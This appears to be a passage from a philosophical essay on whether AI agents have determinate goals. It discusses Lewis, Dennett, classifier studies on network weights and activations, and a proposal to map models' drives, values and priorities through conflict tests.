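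Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, argues that we should interpret an individual's states by the role they play in most members of its kind. Suppose that, in a certain model of calculator, a particular internal state means that a particular number is stored in memory. If one calculator of that model has a fault that changes the state's effects, we would still say that it is storing the number.

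Lewis accepted that some of Karl's desires may be indeterminate if it is unclear which kind Karl belongs to, or if the best interpretations of that kind tie. It is harder to say what kind a neural network belongs to. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents trained in the same way, apart from the random seed, could prefer different things.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks may implement the same goal in different ways, so there may be no common internal sign of it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against realism. The weights determine everything a network does, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups must come from their weights, even if these classifiers could not detect it.

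Xu and Rivera had more success with activations. They trained some language models to predict one random word or word fragment in each text and others to predict all of them. A classifier could distinguish the two groups, and it still worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems. But Xu and Rivera assumed that sparser feedback makes a model more goal-directed, so the classifier may have detected how the models were trained rather than anything about what they want.

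Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while internally tracking only "something yellow". A realist could reply that this mouse wants yellow things, which happen to be cheese where it lives. To test this, a researcher would have to look inside the network and also replace the cheese with something else yellow. More generally, a realist should change internal states directly and check whether the changes have the expected effects in several environments and in other agents of the same kind.

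### Many goals and no single one above them

An agent may also have many goals, each triggered by certain contexts, with no overarching goal. The maze mouse may be a simple example. There can still be a fact about what such an agent wants in general, but it will be a fact about which goals the agent has and when each one guides its behaviour.

A long enough list of goals, like the patchwork of proxies, could fit any behaviour and so explain nothing. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it in full. Suppose a picture of 900 black and white dots shows five black bars with a few stray dots. The bars are a real pattern because describing them and listing the exceptions takes less information than giving the colour of every dot. A picture of random dots has no such shorter description. By the same test, ten drives that account for thousands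 of an agent's choices would be a real pattern, but a new drive for every choice would not.

In 2026, a group of AI safety researchers proposed studying a model's "motivational structure", as distinct from its intentions, which are whatever it is pursuing in a particular conversation or task. Motivational structure includes drives (fairly stable tendencies towards certain actions or outcomes), values (standards for what is good or bad) and priorities (which determine which drive or value overrides another). The researchers hope to reconstruct these from a model's behaviour, explanations and internals. The result would resemble the written principles developers use to guide training, but would describe the priorities the model actually has.

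For example, a model might be disposed both to help users and to avoid harm. Seeing it help with harmless requests and refuse plainly dangerous ones doesn't tell researchers how serious a risk has to be before caution overrides helpfulness. To find that boundary, they would need to test requests where the two drives conflict, with varying benefits and risks. If the boundary for chemistry questions also predicted the model's answers about computer security, that would be evidence of a general priority. If every subject had its own boundary, the model might have no overall ranking of the two drives. Priorities could also form a circle, with honesty overriding kindness, kindness overriding obedience and obedience overriding honesty.

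According to the proposal, a model's motivational structure may be as hard to put into words as a writer's style. One reader said that maps of a model's motives can easily become messy, and preferred to investigate the motives behind particular cases of misbehaviour.

If agents have many goals, two agents can want different things even if they act alike in every environment they will ever meet. One may have a drive that nothing ever triggers, or the two may share the same drives but rank them differently and never face a conflict between them. Researchers should therefore look for new triggers and create conflicts between drives that earlier tests examined separately. For example, two models that are both helpful and cautious may rank helpfulness and caution in opposite orders, and nobody would notice until a user needed help with something risky.
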